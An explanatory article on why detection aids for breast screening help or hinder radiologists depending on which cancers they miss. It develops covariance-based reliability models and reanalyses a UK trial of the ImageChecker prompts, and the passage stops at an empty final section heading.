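# Selective failure of automated decision aids and its effect on the people who use them

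## Why an aid's average accuracy does not predict how well its users will do

An automated decision aid is a computer system whose output a person sees before making their own decision. Air traffic controllers use such aids to spot aircraft on a collision course, writers use them to check spelling, and doctors use them to find signs of disease on X-ray images. The main figure reported for an aid is usually how often it is right. That figure does not show how much the aid improves people's decisions, because correct output prevents an error only when the user would otherwise have made one.

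Two aids with the same average accuracy can prevent different numbers of errors, depending on which cases they miss. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with breast cancer, 80 have an obvious tumour that any doctor sees on an X-ray, and 20 have a faint one that doctors miss four times in five. A doctor working alone therefore misses 16 of the 100 cancers on average. Two aids each mark the tumour in 90 patients, but Aid A leaves 10 obvious tumours unmarked and Aid B leaves 10 faint ones. If the doctor always recognises a marked tumour and otherwise does exactly as well as when working alone, the doctor misses no cancers with Aid A and an average of 8 with Aid B, which is half as many as without an aid.

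Two more extreme aids, C and D, make the gap between accuracy and usefulness wider still.

| Aid | Plain tumours left unmarked (of 80) | Faint tumours left unmarked (of 20) | Aid's failure rate | Cancers the doctor misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 16 |
| A | 10 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10% | 8 |
| C | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 20% | 16 |

Aid C fails on four in five cancers but helps this doctor more than Aid D, which fails on one in five and makes no difference to the doctor's results. The numbers are invented, but *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) makes the same point about real screening software: an algorithm that was especially good at the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful even if it was much worse at most of the others. The example depends heavily on the assumption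 that a missing mark does not affect the doctor's own judgement.

### Terms

A *case* is one item to decide, which in breast screening is one patient's set of mammograms (breast X-rays). The *reader* is the person who makes the final decision whether to recall the patient for further tests. A *false negative* is a decision not to recall a patient who has cancer, and a *false positive* is a decision to recall a healthy patient. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with cancer whom the reader recalls, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom the reader does not recall. False negatives are the more serious error in screening, but needless recalls and biopsies also harm healthy people and cost money.

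The same terms apply to the aid once we define when it is right. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on the risks and benefits of such tools, counts the aid as right about a cancer if it marks the cancer's location, even if it also marks other places. On a healthy patient's films, any mark counts as an error.

The *difficulty* of a case is the probability that a randomly chosen reader, working without the aid, gets it wrong. Researchers estimate it by giving the case to many readers and counting the wrong decisions. Strigini and colleagues count any wrong decision as a "failure", even where the image is misleading and no reader could have done better, so the term does not imply blame. They say readers' false negative rate may be well over 10%, which is very high by the standards of reliability engineering.

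*Covariance* measures whether two quantities tend to be high together, in this case the aid's and the doctor's chances of failing on a case. In the example, the unaided doctor fails on 16% of the cancers and Aid B on 10%. If those failures were independent, the doctor and Aid B would both fail on about 1.6 cancers in 100. But they both fail on 8, so the covariance is positive, at 6.4 per 100. Aid A and the doctor never fail on the same cancer, so their covariance is negative, at −1.6 per 100.

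### Detection prompts in mammography

Breast screening is the best-studied example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an early aid for it, the ImageChecker M1000, on 26 June 1998. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the system marks regions of a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again after the initial reading, to reduce oversights.

The software uses pattern-recognition algorithms to search a digitised copy of the film for features that might indicate cancer, and marks each one with a *prompt*. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a system in which an asterisk stands for a mass and a triangle for microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. The reader is meant to interpret the original films before looking at the prompts, then go back to anything overlooked and revise the decision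 if necessary.

This procedure is based on dividing the reader's job into two steps. The reader first detects features worth examining, then classifies each as probably cancer or probably harmless. Prompts are meant to help only with detection, for instance when the reader's attention lapses. The reader still does the classification, so a correct prompt makes no difference if the reader looks directly at a tumour and dismisses it. In the device's labelling, the makers also warned users not to dismiss a suspicious finding just because the software had not marked it.

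A prompt is in any case weak evidence of cancer. Developers tune these aids to miss few cancers, which leads to many false prompts. The system in the study of prompt size was set to detect about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications, and at that setting it produced 2.5 false marks per patient. Since fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, nearly every prompt a reader sees in ordinary work is false. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, reports that radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks in Freer and Ulissey's study of such an aid at a community breast centre.

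High average sensitivity can also hide large differences between kinds of cancer. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, gives a sensitivity of 98–99% for malignant microcalcifications, but 75–89%, and in some cases only 50%, for other signs of malignancy. Only 15–20% of the cancers that screening detects appear as microcalcifications, so the aids work best on a minority of these cancers. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested an aid on earlier mammograms, originally passed as negative, of women whose cancer was found between screening rounds. The aid marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers had classed as false negatives of the original reading, but only 5 of the 20 that they had classed as showing minimal signs. These numbers are small, but they fit the pattern of Aid B, which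 helps less as the signs get fainter.

The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) requires makers of these aids to describe how the device performs by itself and also to show that readers do better with it. The test data must include enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each. As before, the device may direct the clinician's attention but may not recommend a diagnosis.

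### What a second look can correct

A second look at the same films can help in two ways, whether it comes from software or from a second radiologist, as was the practice in the UK when Strigini and colleagues wrote. First, it can catch random lapses, which are unlikely to happen twice on the same film. If a tired reader overlooks an obvious tumour one time in ten, two such readers working independently will both overlook it only one time in a hundred.

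Other errors are systematic. Every reader and every algorithm is worse at some cases than at others, and repetition does little to correct this. A tumour that looks like normal tissue to nine readers in ten will get past two readers picked at random 81% of the time. *Diversity*, meaning a second look with different weak spots, helps with these errors. Any fairly accurate aid can supply repetition, but it supplies diversity only if it fails on different cases from the reader.

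The two benefits are hard to tell apart in Freer and Ulissey's results. In their study the aid detected 40 of 49 cancers and the radiologists detected 41. Their average accuracy was almost the same, yet using the aid raised the number of cancers found by 19.5%, from 41 to 49. The aid seems to have found all eight cancers that the radiologists had missed. Those eight could have been momentary oversights that any second look would have caught, or cancers of a kind that radiologists reliably overlook. The 49 also appear to include only cancers that the aid or the radiologists found, so the count would leave out any that both missed, which are the cases that would reveal a shared weakness.

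### Origin in software reliability

The practice of studying joint failure case by case comes from software engineering. Engineers install spare components to protect a system against hardware breakdown, but a second copy of a program does not protect against a design mistake, because the copy contains the same mistake. Some engineers therefore had separate teams write versions of a program to the same specification, ran the versions side by side, and compared the outputs. They hoped the versions would fail independently, so that if each failed once in a thousand uses, both would fail together only once in a million.

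In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) considered all the programmers who might write a program and, for each possible input, the proportion who would produce a version that fails on it. They proved that versions drawn at random from this population fail independently only if that proportion is the same for practically every input. In most real tasks, some inputs are harder than others, so the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicated.

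*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example of how large the effect can be. Of five possible inputs, one makes up 99% of use, and every version handles it correctly. The other four are rare, and between 10% and 70% of versions fail on each. A randomly chosen version fails with probability 0.0058. If versions failed independently, two would fail together with probability 0.0000336, but the true value is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. One version's failure is strong evidence that the input is a hard one, so the other version then has a 64% chance of failing too.

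Experiments supported the theory but also showed a benefit from diversity. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far too often for their failures to be plausibly independent. Systems that used the majority output of three versions were still about ten times as reliable as single versions on average, though some were less reliable than the best single versions.

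Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, then asked what happens if the teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing routines. What is hard under one method may be easy under another, so versions built with different methods should fail together less often. In theory, they should fail together even less often than independent versions would, which is the negative covariance of Aid A. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that engineers could count on this in practice, and they describe the one data set they mention in which it appeared as rather contrived.

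Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extended the argument to redundant components in general, and Strigini and colleagues applied it to a person working with an aid. A radiologist and a pattern-matching algorithm presumably differ more than any two teams of programmers. That gives some reason to expect them to find different cases hard, but experience with software shows that this can't be assumed without measuring it.

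### Failing together and causing failure

The analogy with software is inexact because a reader sees the aid's prompts, whereas program versions of this kind run without access to one another's output. When the aid and the reader fail on the same case, the reader may have failed because the aid did, or both may have failed because the case was hard.

Strigini and colleagues point out that records of joint failure cannot by themselves distinguish between these explanations. For example, 100 cancers might look alike in a trial's records although half are plain and half are faint. Suppose the aid fails on 10% of the plain ones and 90% of the faint ones, and the reader has the same failure rates but ignores the prompts. The reader will then fail on 82% of the cancers the aid left unmarked and 18% of those it marked, and so will seem to be following the aid closely. Dividing the cases into finer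 categories would show that the prompts had no effect, but a trial may not have enough data for that.

The more direct check is to have readers judge the same cases with and without the aid. Alberdi and colleagues use the term *automation bias* for cases where people make more errors with a computer's help than without it, so unaided readings are needed to establish it. If the aid and its readers merely find the same cases hard, the aid has to get better at those cases, but if missing prompts lead readers to dismiss cancers they would otherwise have recalled, the way people use the aid also needs attention. Both can happen at once, and the reanalysis of a large UK trial found signs of both.

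The doctor in the opening example was not influenced in this way. Suppose instead that the doctor takes a missing prompt as reassurance, and so fails to recall half of the unmarked tumours they would otherwise have recognised. The number of missed cancers rises from 0 to 5 with Aid A, from 8 to 9 with Aid B, and from 16 to 18 with Aid D, which is now slightly worse than no aid. With Aid C, it rises from 0 to 40.

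## A model of reader and aid, and its covariance term

Strigini and colleagues built two models of how often a reader misses a cancer when working with an aid. In both, the reader and the aid are components of a single system, and the reader's decision is the system's output. The models cover only patients who have cancer, so every failure is a missed cancer. Equations of the same form, with different numbers, would describe needless recalls of healthy patients. They first modelled how readers ought to use prompts, but came to doubt that readers work that way and replaced that model with one that assumes much less.

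### The parallel detection model

In the first model, readers follow the recommended procedure and examine any area the aid marks as carefully as the areas they noticed themselves. A tumour then goes unexamined only if the reader overlooks it and the aid fails to mark it. The only other way to miss a cancer is for the reader to examine the tumour and wrongly classify it as harmless.

For example, suppose a reader overlooks 10% of cancers and dismisses 10% of those they examine. Working alone, they overlook 10 cancers in 100 and dismiss 9 of the other 90, so they miss 19. Now add an aid that also overlooks 10% of cancers, independently of the reader. Both overlook the same cancer only once in 100, so the reader examines the other 99, dismisses 9.9 of them and misses 10.9 in total. Even with a perfect aid, the reader would miss 10, because prompts don't improve classification in this model.

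The independence in this example is more plausible for a single case than for a whole set of cases. The reader searches before seeing any prompts, so whether they overlook a particular tumour should depend on the tumour and not on the aid's output. If the aid overlooks the tumour in case x with probability m(x) and the reader does so with probability h(x), both overlook it with probability m(x)h(x). The overall rate is the average of this product across cases, and the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

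P(both overlook) = E[m] E[h] + cov(m, h)

Here E[m] is the average of m(x), weighted by how common each case is. The expression has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's result for two programs written by different methods. In the example, a covariance of 0.04 would raise the share of tumours that both the reader and the aid overlook from 1% to 5%, and the share of cancers missed from 10.9% to 14.5%, although neither has become less accurate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the covariance between a person's errors and an AI system's "excess joint error" in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

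Strigini and colleagues gave up the parallel model for several reasons, although, if it were right, analysts could take some of its values from the plentiful data on unaided readers. Readers may not detect and classify in separate steps. Nobody can observe the list of features that would pass from one step to the next, so it is hard to measure a failure rate for either. Prompts may also change how well readers do both steps. For instance, a reader who expects the software to catch oversights might search less carefully, and might judge a marked area differently from one they found themselves.

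A trial also cannot easily make readers follow the procedure. Researchers can ask them to study the films first, but looking at the films and prompts together is probably quicker, and readers may do so without realising it. Strigini and colleagues suggest it may be worth designing working procedures to make the model's assumptions true. Without evidence that the assumptions are true, they wanted a more general model.

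### The sequential model

The replacement, which they call the sequential model, does not divide the reader's work into steps. The aid processes the films, the reader sees the films together with the aid's output, and the reader decides. The model needs four quantities for each class of cases x:

- p(x), the share of all cancers that belong to the class
- m(x), the probability that the aid fails on a case of that class
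- r(x), the probability that the reader fails when the aid is right
- w(x), the probability that the reader fails when the aid is wrong.

In a given class, the reader fails after correct output with probability (1 − m(x)) r(x) and after incorrect output with probability m(x) w(x). Adding these and averaging over the classes gives the reader's overall failure rate:

P(reader fails) = Σ p(x) [(1 − m(x)) r(x) + m(x) w(x)]

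The equation makes no assumption about how the aid influences the reader, who may follow every prompt, ignore them all, or do better when the aid fails.

The model uses classes of cases because its quantities cannot be estimated for individual cases. Littlewood and colleagues point out that software in general, if it fails on a particular input, will fail on it again whenever the same conditions recur. An aid therefore either marks the tumour on a given digital image or does not, and researchers can observe the reader's response to only one of the two outputs. In a class of similar cases, m(x) is the share the aid gets wrong. The aid will usually be right about some of these cases and wrong about others, so both r(x) and w(x) can be estimated.

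The equation is easier to interpret if we define t(x) = w(x) − r(x) and collect the terms:

P(reader fails) = Σ p(x) [r(x) + m(x) t(x)]

The reader fails at the rate r(x) even when the aid is right, and the aid's failures add m(x) t(x) to that rate. The *dependence index* t(x), which Strigini and colleagues call the importance index or the coherence index, measures how closely the reader's success follows the aid's. If t(x) is 1, the reader is right exactly when the aid is right, and if it is 0, the reader fails equally often whether the aid is right or wrong.

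The index does not measure how much better or worse the reader does with the aid than without it. If readers come to mistrust the prompts and disregard them completely, t(x) is 0 for every class, but the readers may still do worse than they would alone because the prompts distract them. A high t(x) does not necessarily mean that the aid influences the reader, because the class may still mix plain cases with faint ones. It is also not necessarily a sign of poor judgement. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) warn that even the term "over-reliance" may reflect a misunderstanding of what happens when people fail along with their aids.

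The last step is to average m(x) t(x) over the classes, which produces a covariance in the same way as before:

P(reader fails) = E[r] + E[m] E[t] + cov(m, t)

The first term is the average failure rate of readers whose aid is right. The second is how much the aid's failures would add to that rate if they were spread evenly over the classes, or if readers depended on the aid equally in all of them. The *covariance term* corrects for the fact that usually neither condition holds. It is positive if the aid tends to fail in the classes where readers depend on it most, and negative if it tends to fail where they depend on it least.

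The covariance in the parallel model was high when the reader and the aid overlooked the same tumours, but cov(m, t) is high only if the aid fails often on tumours where its failures make a large difference to the reader's results. Some tumours that are hard for both therefore add little to it. If readers dismiss a certain kind of tumour 85% of the time when it is marked and 90% of the time when it is not, t(x) is only 0.05, and a better aid would hardly help.

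### An example with two classes

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with an invented example, whose values they describe as realistic in order of magnitude. The example divides cancers into easy and difficult. Difficult cancers make up 20% of those in a trial but only 10% of those in the field (ordinary screening).

| Class | Share in trial | Share in field | Aid fails, m | Reader fails when aid is wrong, w | Reader fails when aid is right, r | Dependence, t |
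|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Difficult | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The reader's failure rate is 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.04 = 0.143 on easy cancers and 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.605 on difficult ones. Weighting these rates by each class's share of cancers gives an overall failure rate of 0.235 in the trial and 0.189 in the field. The reader misses a smaller share of cancers in the field only because difficult ones are rarer there.

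The field figure is the sum of the three terms in the last equation. The average of r is 0.166. The aid's average failure rate on cancers is 0.104 and the average of t is 0.086, so the product of the averages is 0.009. The covariance is 0.014, which brings the total to 0.189. The aid's failures therefore add 0.023 to the reader's failure rate, or 23 missed cancers in 1,000. Covariance accounts for about 60% of that increase, and an estimate based only on the averages would give 9 in 1,000.

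With only two classes, the covariance is the product of the two class shares, the difference in m between the classes, and the difference in t. In the field this is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.34 × 0.46 = 0.014. In the trial, where the classes are more evenly mixed, it is 0.025. The covariance term therefore depends on the case mix as well as on the reader and the aid, so a value measured in a trial does not carry over to ordinary use.

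An aid's average failure rate can stay the same while its failures move from one class to another. The next table compares the example aid with two hypothetical aids that also fail on 10.4% of cancers in the field. The comparison assumes that readers respond to correct and incorrect output as before.

| Aid fails on easy cancers | Aid fails on difficult cancers | Average | Covariance term | Reader fails |
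|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6% | 0% | 10.4% | −0.005 | 17.0% |
| 7% | 41% | 10.4% | 0.014 | 18.9% |
| 0.4% | 100% | 10.4% | 0.041 | 21.6% |

With the worst of these aids, the reader misses 46 more cancers in 1,000 than with the best.

### The floor

On a graph of the reader's failure rate against the aid's failure rate, m(x), each class is a straight line with slope t(x). The line runs from r(x), where the aid never fails, to w(x), where it always fails. Improving the aid moves the class down its line, but the reader's failure rate cannot fall below r(x). In the example, a perfect aid would reduce the field failure rate from 18.9% to 16.6%, preventing only about one in eight of the missed cancers.

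The rest are cancers that the reader misses despite a correct prompt, mostly by misclassifying them. Strigini and colleagues note that lowering r(x) requires changing the reader's skills. Because r(x) makes up most of the failures here, training readers could achieve more than any improvement to the detection software.

### Comparison with the unaided reader

The model predicts how often an aided reader fails but does not show whether the aid is worth having, because it contains no failure rate for readers without one. If we call that rate u(x), the aid helps in a class only if

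r(x) + m(x) t(x) < u(x)

If t(x) is positive, this is the same as requiring that m(x) be below a *break-even failure rate*:

m(x) < (u(x) − r(x)) / t(x)

Above this rate, readers would do better without the aid. The difference u(x) − r(x) is the benefit of correct output, and w(x) − u(x) is the harm done by incorrect output. Their sum is t(x), so the break-even rate is the benefit divided by t(x). For example, if incorrect output does twice as much harm as correct output does good, the aid must be correct more than two-thirds of the time to be worth using.

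Strigini and colleagues give no values for u(x) in their example, so the next table uses assumed rates: unaided readers miss 15% of easy cancers and 60% of difficult ones.

| Class | Unaided reader fails, u (assumed) | Break-even rate | Aid fails, m | Aided reader fails | Effect of aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.143 | Fewer misses |
| Difficult | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.605 | Slightly more misses |

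On these assumptions, the aid helps with easy cancers, where its failure rate is well below the break-even rate, and does slight harm with difficult ones. Out of 1,000 cancers in the field, readers with the aid would find about 6.5 more easy ones and 0.5 fewer difficult ones. The overall share missed would fall slightly, from 19.5% to 18.9%, and a trial that reported only the total would not show that the aid makes readers worse at finding the cancers they most need help with.

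The conclusion about the difficult class depends heavily on the assumed value of u. If unaided readers missed 65% of difficult cancers, the break-even rate would be 0.50 and the aid would help there too. The other values in the example would stay the same, so even perfect estimates of m(x), r(x) and w(x) alone cannot show whether an aid does good or harm.

In the opening example, the doctor who does exactly as well with an unmarked tumour as when working alone has w(x) = u(x), so the break-even rate is 1 and no aid can do harm. For the doctor who takes a missing prompt as reassurance, the break-even rate is 0 for obvious tumours, because that doctor never misses them when working alone and can only do worse with the aid. For faint tumours, the break-even rate is about 0.89. Aid D fails on all the faint tumours, so its failure rate there is above break-even.

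Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, found that the missing quantity mattered when they tried to estimate w(x) for the model. The UK trial that supplied their data included only about 16 cancers that the aid had missed, so they ran an extra study in which 20 readers saw 30 cancers, 20 of them missed by the aid. Every reader used the aid, because the researchers wanted only the failure rates of aided readers. The readers recalled surprisingly few of the cancers, and the researchers could not tell whether the aid had misled the readers or the cancers were just hard to see. To find out, they needed a second study, in which 19 other readers judged the same films without the aid.

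*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) presents a later model that includes the unaided person from the start. It also divides cases into classes, and for each class it compares the average error, or *loss*, of the person alone, the algorithm alone and the person using the algorithm. In the paper's example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On average, the doctors are wrong by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.5, but the algorithm is better than the doctors on one of two equally common types of patient and worse on the other. If the doctors rely mainly on themselves where the algorithm is better, and mainly on the algorithm where it is worse, their average error rises to 0.79 grades. If they instead give more weight to whichever is better for each type, it falls to 0.53.

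Donahue and colleagues studied *complementarity*, where a person with an algorithm does better than either would alone. They prove that this too depends on a covariance. People must give their own judgement the most weight in the classes where the algorithm does worst compared with them. If the algorithm is better on average, this covariance must exceed the average gap between person and algorithm, multiplied by the average weight that people give their own judgement. Complementarity is possible even if both find the same classes hard, as long as the algorithm's advantage varies enough from class to class.

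Their model assumes that, within each class, the aided person's loss lies between the unaided person's and the algorithm's. On this assumption, complementarity always requires the aided person to do worse than the unaided person in some class of cases. If the aided person did better in every class, the algorithm would have to do at least as well as the aided person in every class, so the aided person could at best match the algorithm.

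The model of Strigini and colleagues has no such limit. In the difficult class above, the aid fails on 41% of cancers, the unaided reader is assumed to miss 60%, and the aided reader misses 60.5%, which is worse than both. A model should allow for this result, because automation bias can produce it. For a detection aid, the comparison with the unaided reader matters more than the comparison with the aid alone, because the aid produces too many false prompts to make recall decisions by itself.

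### What the model assumes

The model's accuracy depends on how cases are divided into classes. The cases in a class should have similar values of m(x), r(x) and w(x), so that estimates from a trial still apply when the case mix changes. Strigini and colleagues expected analysts to use a few classes based on easily identified features, but acknowledged that it will often be hard to tell whether the cases in a class are similar enough.

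In the two-class example, suppose the trial's analysts put all the cancers into one class. They would find that readers miss 17.6% of cancers when the aid is right and 60.8% when it is wrong, and both figures would be correct for the trial. But if they applied these figures to the field, where the aid fails on 10.4% of cancers, they would predict that readers miss 22.1%, when the true figure is 18.9%. The prediction is wrong because the trial had twice the field's share of difficult cancers, which affects the pooled figures for readers as well as the aid's failure rate.

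Differences between readers cause less trouble. The equation adds up terms in r(x) and t(x), so using their average values for a group of readers gives the correct average failure rate for the group, as long as the more skilled readers get the same mix of cases as the rest.

The model also assumes that r(x) and w(x) stay the same when the aid changes. If they do, and t(x) is positive, making the aid fail less often always helps. But readers might become less attentive as an aid improves, or better at spotting its mistakes as they gain experience. Their behaviour could also change with how common cancer is, and it is far more common in trials than in ordinary screening. Strigini and colleagues therefore recommend the equation as a guide to small changes in the aid.

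A redesign meant to make an aid more useful could also make people less willing to use it. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), which cites earlier work by Lu and Yin, describes this problem for AI systems designed to correct people's errors. Such a system often disagrees with people who are confident but mistaken. They may then trust it less and ignore its advice in the cases where it would have helped them most. In the model, m(x) would fall in those classes but r(x) would rise, because people would fail more often despite correct advice.

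Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe another way a better aid could make decisions worse. In their model, a worker combines her own evidence about a question with the AI's. The AI's evidence may overlap with hers, and if she treats it as independent, she counts the shared part twice. According to their formula, a worker who is right 84% of the time by herself will be right only 83% of the time if she gives full weight to an AI that has a quarter of her evidence and nothing new. An AI with no evidence would not have lowered her accuracy. More generally, if the overlap is large enough, making a weak AI somewhat stronger reduces her accuracy.

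It is less clear how often people double-count in this way. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to the answers of 643 people who worked with one of two language models. They could estimate precisely how much weight people gave the AI's evidence, but only roughly how well people allowed for the overlap. People behaved almost the same with the stronger language model as with the weaker one. This suggests that people may not adjust much to an aid's quality, although r(x) and w(x) could still change if the better aid's advice had different content.

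In breast screening, there is good reason to expect readers not to react to small improvements in the aid, because cancer is rare among screened women. An aid that fails on 10.4% of cancers would miss cancer in at most about 10 of every 10,000 women screened, and a reader would have little chance of noticing if an update halved that number. Alberdi and colleagues were more worried about their extra study, where the aid missed two-thirds of the cancers. Readers who noticed might have changed how they used the prompts, so the researchers matched the new films to the earlier ones as closely as they could.

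False prompts are much easier to notice. If a developer set the aid to mark more places so that it missed fewer cancers, readers would see extra false marks on healthy women's films all day. If they responded by paying less attention to all prompts, r(x) would rise, and they could miss more cancers even though the aid missed fewer.

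## The UK trial of mammography prompts, reanalysed by case difficulty

*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) describes a UK trial in which the same readers judged the same cases with and without prompts from the ImageChecker M1000. On average, the prompts made no significant difference to readers' decisions.

Strigini's team at City University London obtained the raw data and looked for effects that might not show in the average. In their main reanalyses, published in 2005 and 2013, they concluded that the prompts had helped some readers with some cancers and hindered other readers with other cancers. They have strong evidence that the same cancers were hard for both readers and the aid, but much weaker evidence that the prompts harmed the best readers' performance.

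### The trial

Fifty readers from five English screening centres took part between January 2001 and July 2002. Thirty were radiologists, 15 were radiographers who read films, and 5 were breast clinicians. They judged films from 180 women, of whom 60 had cancer. Screening had found 40 of these cancers. The other 20 were *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. An expert panel had reviewed the earlier screening films for these 20 and classed the cancers as missed. The researchers chose a mix of easy and difficult cancers, so the set was not necessarily typical of ordinary screening.

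Each reader judged every case twice, once with prompts and once without, and the researchers randomised the order separately for each reader. In both sessions readers had the original films and a digitised copy printed on paper, which showed the prompts in only one session. Readers decided whether to recall each patient as though nobody else would read the films. They all received training on the aid. They knew that the study was about computer-aided detection (CAD), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, which covers a conference talk by Alberdi.

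The 95% confidence interval for average sensitivity, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 0.76 to 0.80 both with and without the aid. For specificity, it was 0.81 to 0.86 without the aid and 0.81 to 0.87 with it. Taylor and colleagues suggested that the aid produced too many false prompts, was relatively poor at finding subtle cancers, and could not help readers decide what a marked feature was. They also thought readers might use the prompts better if they had more time to get used to them.

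The City University team suspected that the prompts had improved some decisions and worsened a similar number. They thought this more likely than the simpler explanation that readers had ignored the prompts.

### Miss rates when the aid was right and when it was wrong

*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) compared how often readers failed to recall cancers that the aid had marked with how often they failed to recall cancers it had missed.

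| Cancers | Unaided readers miss | Aided readers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the aid (45) | 0.140 | 0.124 |
| Missed by the aid (15) | 0.571 | 0.594 |
| All (60) | 0.247 | 0.242 |

With prompts, readers missed slightly fewer of the cancers that the aid marked and slightly more of those it did not mark. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. The unaided miss rate of 0.247 corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.753, a little below the interval that Taylor and colleagues give. This may be because the two teams counted some borderline decisions differently.

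If we treat all the cancers as a single class in the sequential model, r is 0.124 and w is 0.594, so the dependence index is 0.470. This overstates the readers' dependence on the aid, because the cancers that the aid missed were also much harder for people to see. Without prompts, the same readers' miss rate was 0.431 higher for those cancers than for the ones the aid detected. Only the remaining 0.039 can reflect a response to the aid's output. With prompts, the miss rate fell by 0.016 where the aid was right and rose by 0.023 where it was wrong.

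In the manuscript of the 2005 paper, the table of counts behind these rates swaps the labels "with CAD" and "without CAD" for cancers, but not for healthy patients. Taken literally, the labels would mean that prompts made readers worse at detecting the cancers the aid marked and better at detecting those it missed. The paper's text and its table of rates agree with the figures above, as does the 2013 reanalysis, in which the unaided misses add up to the same total.

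### How often readers and the aid missed the same cancers

The prompts cannot have influenced the unaided readings, so these readings show how often readers and the aid miss the same cancers. The data contain 2,994 of the 3,000 decisions expected from 50 readers judging 60 cancers.

| Unaided decisions | Aid marked the cancer | Aid missed the cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader recalled the patient | 1,932 | 321 | 2,253 |
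| Reader missed the cancer | 314 | 427 | 741 |
| Total | 2,246 | 748 | 2,994 |

Readers missed the cancer in 0.247 of these readings, and the aid missed it in 0.250. If their failures were independent, both would miss it in 0.247 × 0.250 = 0.062 of readings, or about 185. In fact both missed it in 427 readings, which is 0.143 of the total and 2.3 times as many. The covariance is the difference:

cov(m, u) = 0.143 − 0.062 = 0.081

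This covariance measures shared difficulty, so it is not the same as the sequential model's covariance term, cov(m, t).

The overlap is very unlikely to be a fluke of the particular cancers in the trial. Alberdi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ for it, but their test treats the 50 readings of each cancer as independent. When each cancer is counted only once, the gap of 0.431 between the two groups is still roughly five times its standard error. The size of the covariance is less certain because it depends on 15 missed cancers and on the researchers' choice of easy and difficult cases.

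The aid also did much worse on the interval cancers, which real screening had missed, marking only 9 of 20 compared with 36 of the 40 cancers that screening had found. The researchers had separated the two groups before any of the 50 readers saw the films, so this comparison does not rely on the trial's own measure of difficulty.

The aid's errors overlapped much less with the readers' errors for healthy patients. The aid put at least one false prompt on about 99 of the 120 healthy cases, and unaided readers wrongly recalled 18.3% of healthy patients. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 15.1% of readings, and the actual figure was 15.6%. The aid was wrong on most healthy cases, which limited how far its errors could be concentrated on the cases readers also got wrong.

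### The possible gain and the actual gain

Alberdi and colleagues estimated how much the prompts could have helped if readers had made the best possible use of them. They assumed that readers would recall every patient whose cancer the aid marked, and would still recall every patient they had recalled without it. This would eliminate the 314 misses on marked cancers, leaving 427 misses. The miss rate would fall by 10.5 percentage points, from 0.247 to 0.143.

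This potential is the probability that the unaided reader fails and the aid does not, and the covariance reduces it directly:

E[u] (1 − E[m]) − cov(m, u) = 0.186 − 0.081 = 0.105

An equally accurate aid whose failures were independent of the readers' could therefore have prevented misses in up to 18.6% of readings. This aid tended to fail on the same cancers as the readers, which reduced that potential benefit by over 40%, regardless of how readers responded to the prompts.

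Warren Burhenne and colleagues made a similar calculation in earlier research on detection aids, and their result was equivalent to a potential improvement of 16.2 points. Alberdi and colleagues note that evaluations based on this work supported the FDA's approval of these aids. Such calculations account for where the aid fails, but they assume that readers never dismiss a correct prompt and never do worse because a prompt is missing.

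With the aid, readers in the UK trial made 35 fewer misses on the cancers it marked, about a ninth of the 314 they could have avoided. But they made 18 more misses on the cancers it did not mark. The net reduction was 17 misses in 2,994 readings, or 0.6 percentage points.

Most of the shortfall came from correct prompts that did not lead to a recall. Aided readers missed marked cancers 279 times, and 144 of those misses were on cancers that more than half of unaided readers had found, so the tumours were not all exceptionally hard to recognise. Colleagues of the City University team watched people use the aid and saw readers explicitly dismiss many prompts as false. Judging by the trial data, some of the dismissed prompts were correct. In the model, misses on marked cancers are part of the floor, r(x).

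Taylor and colleagues ran a second study with cases chosen to suit the aid. A film reader had previously missed all 44 cancers in the set, and the researchers favoured cancers that the aid marked. This selection should reduce the overlap between human and computer failures, so the model predicts a larger gain. The 35 readers' average sensitivity rose from 0.78 to 0.81. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.064, so the result fits the prediction but is also compatible with no gain.

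### Decisions that changed between the two readings

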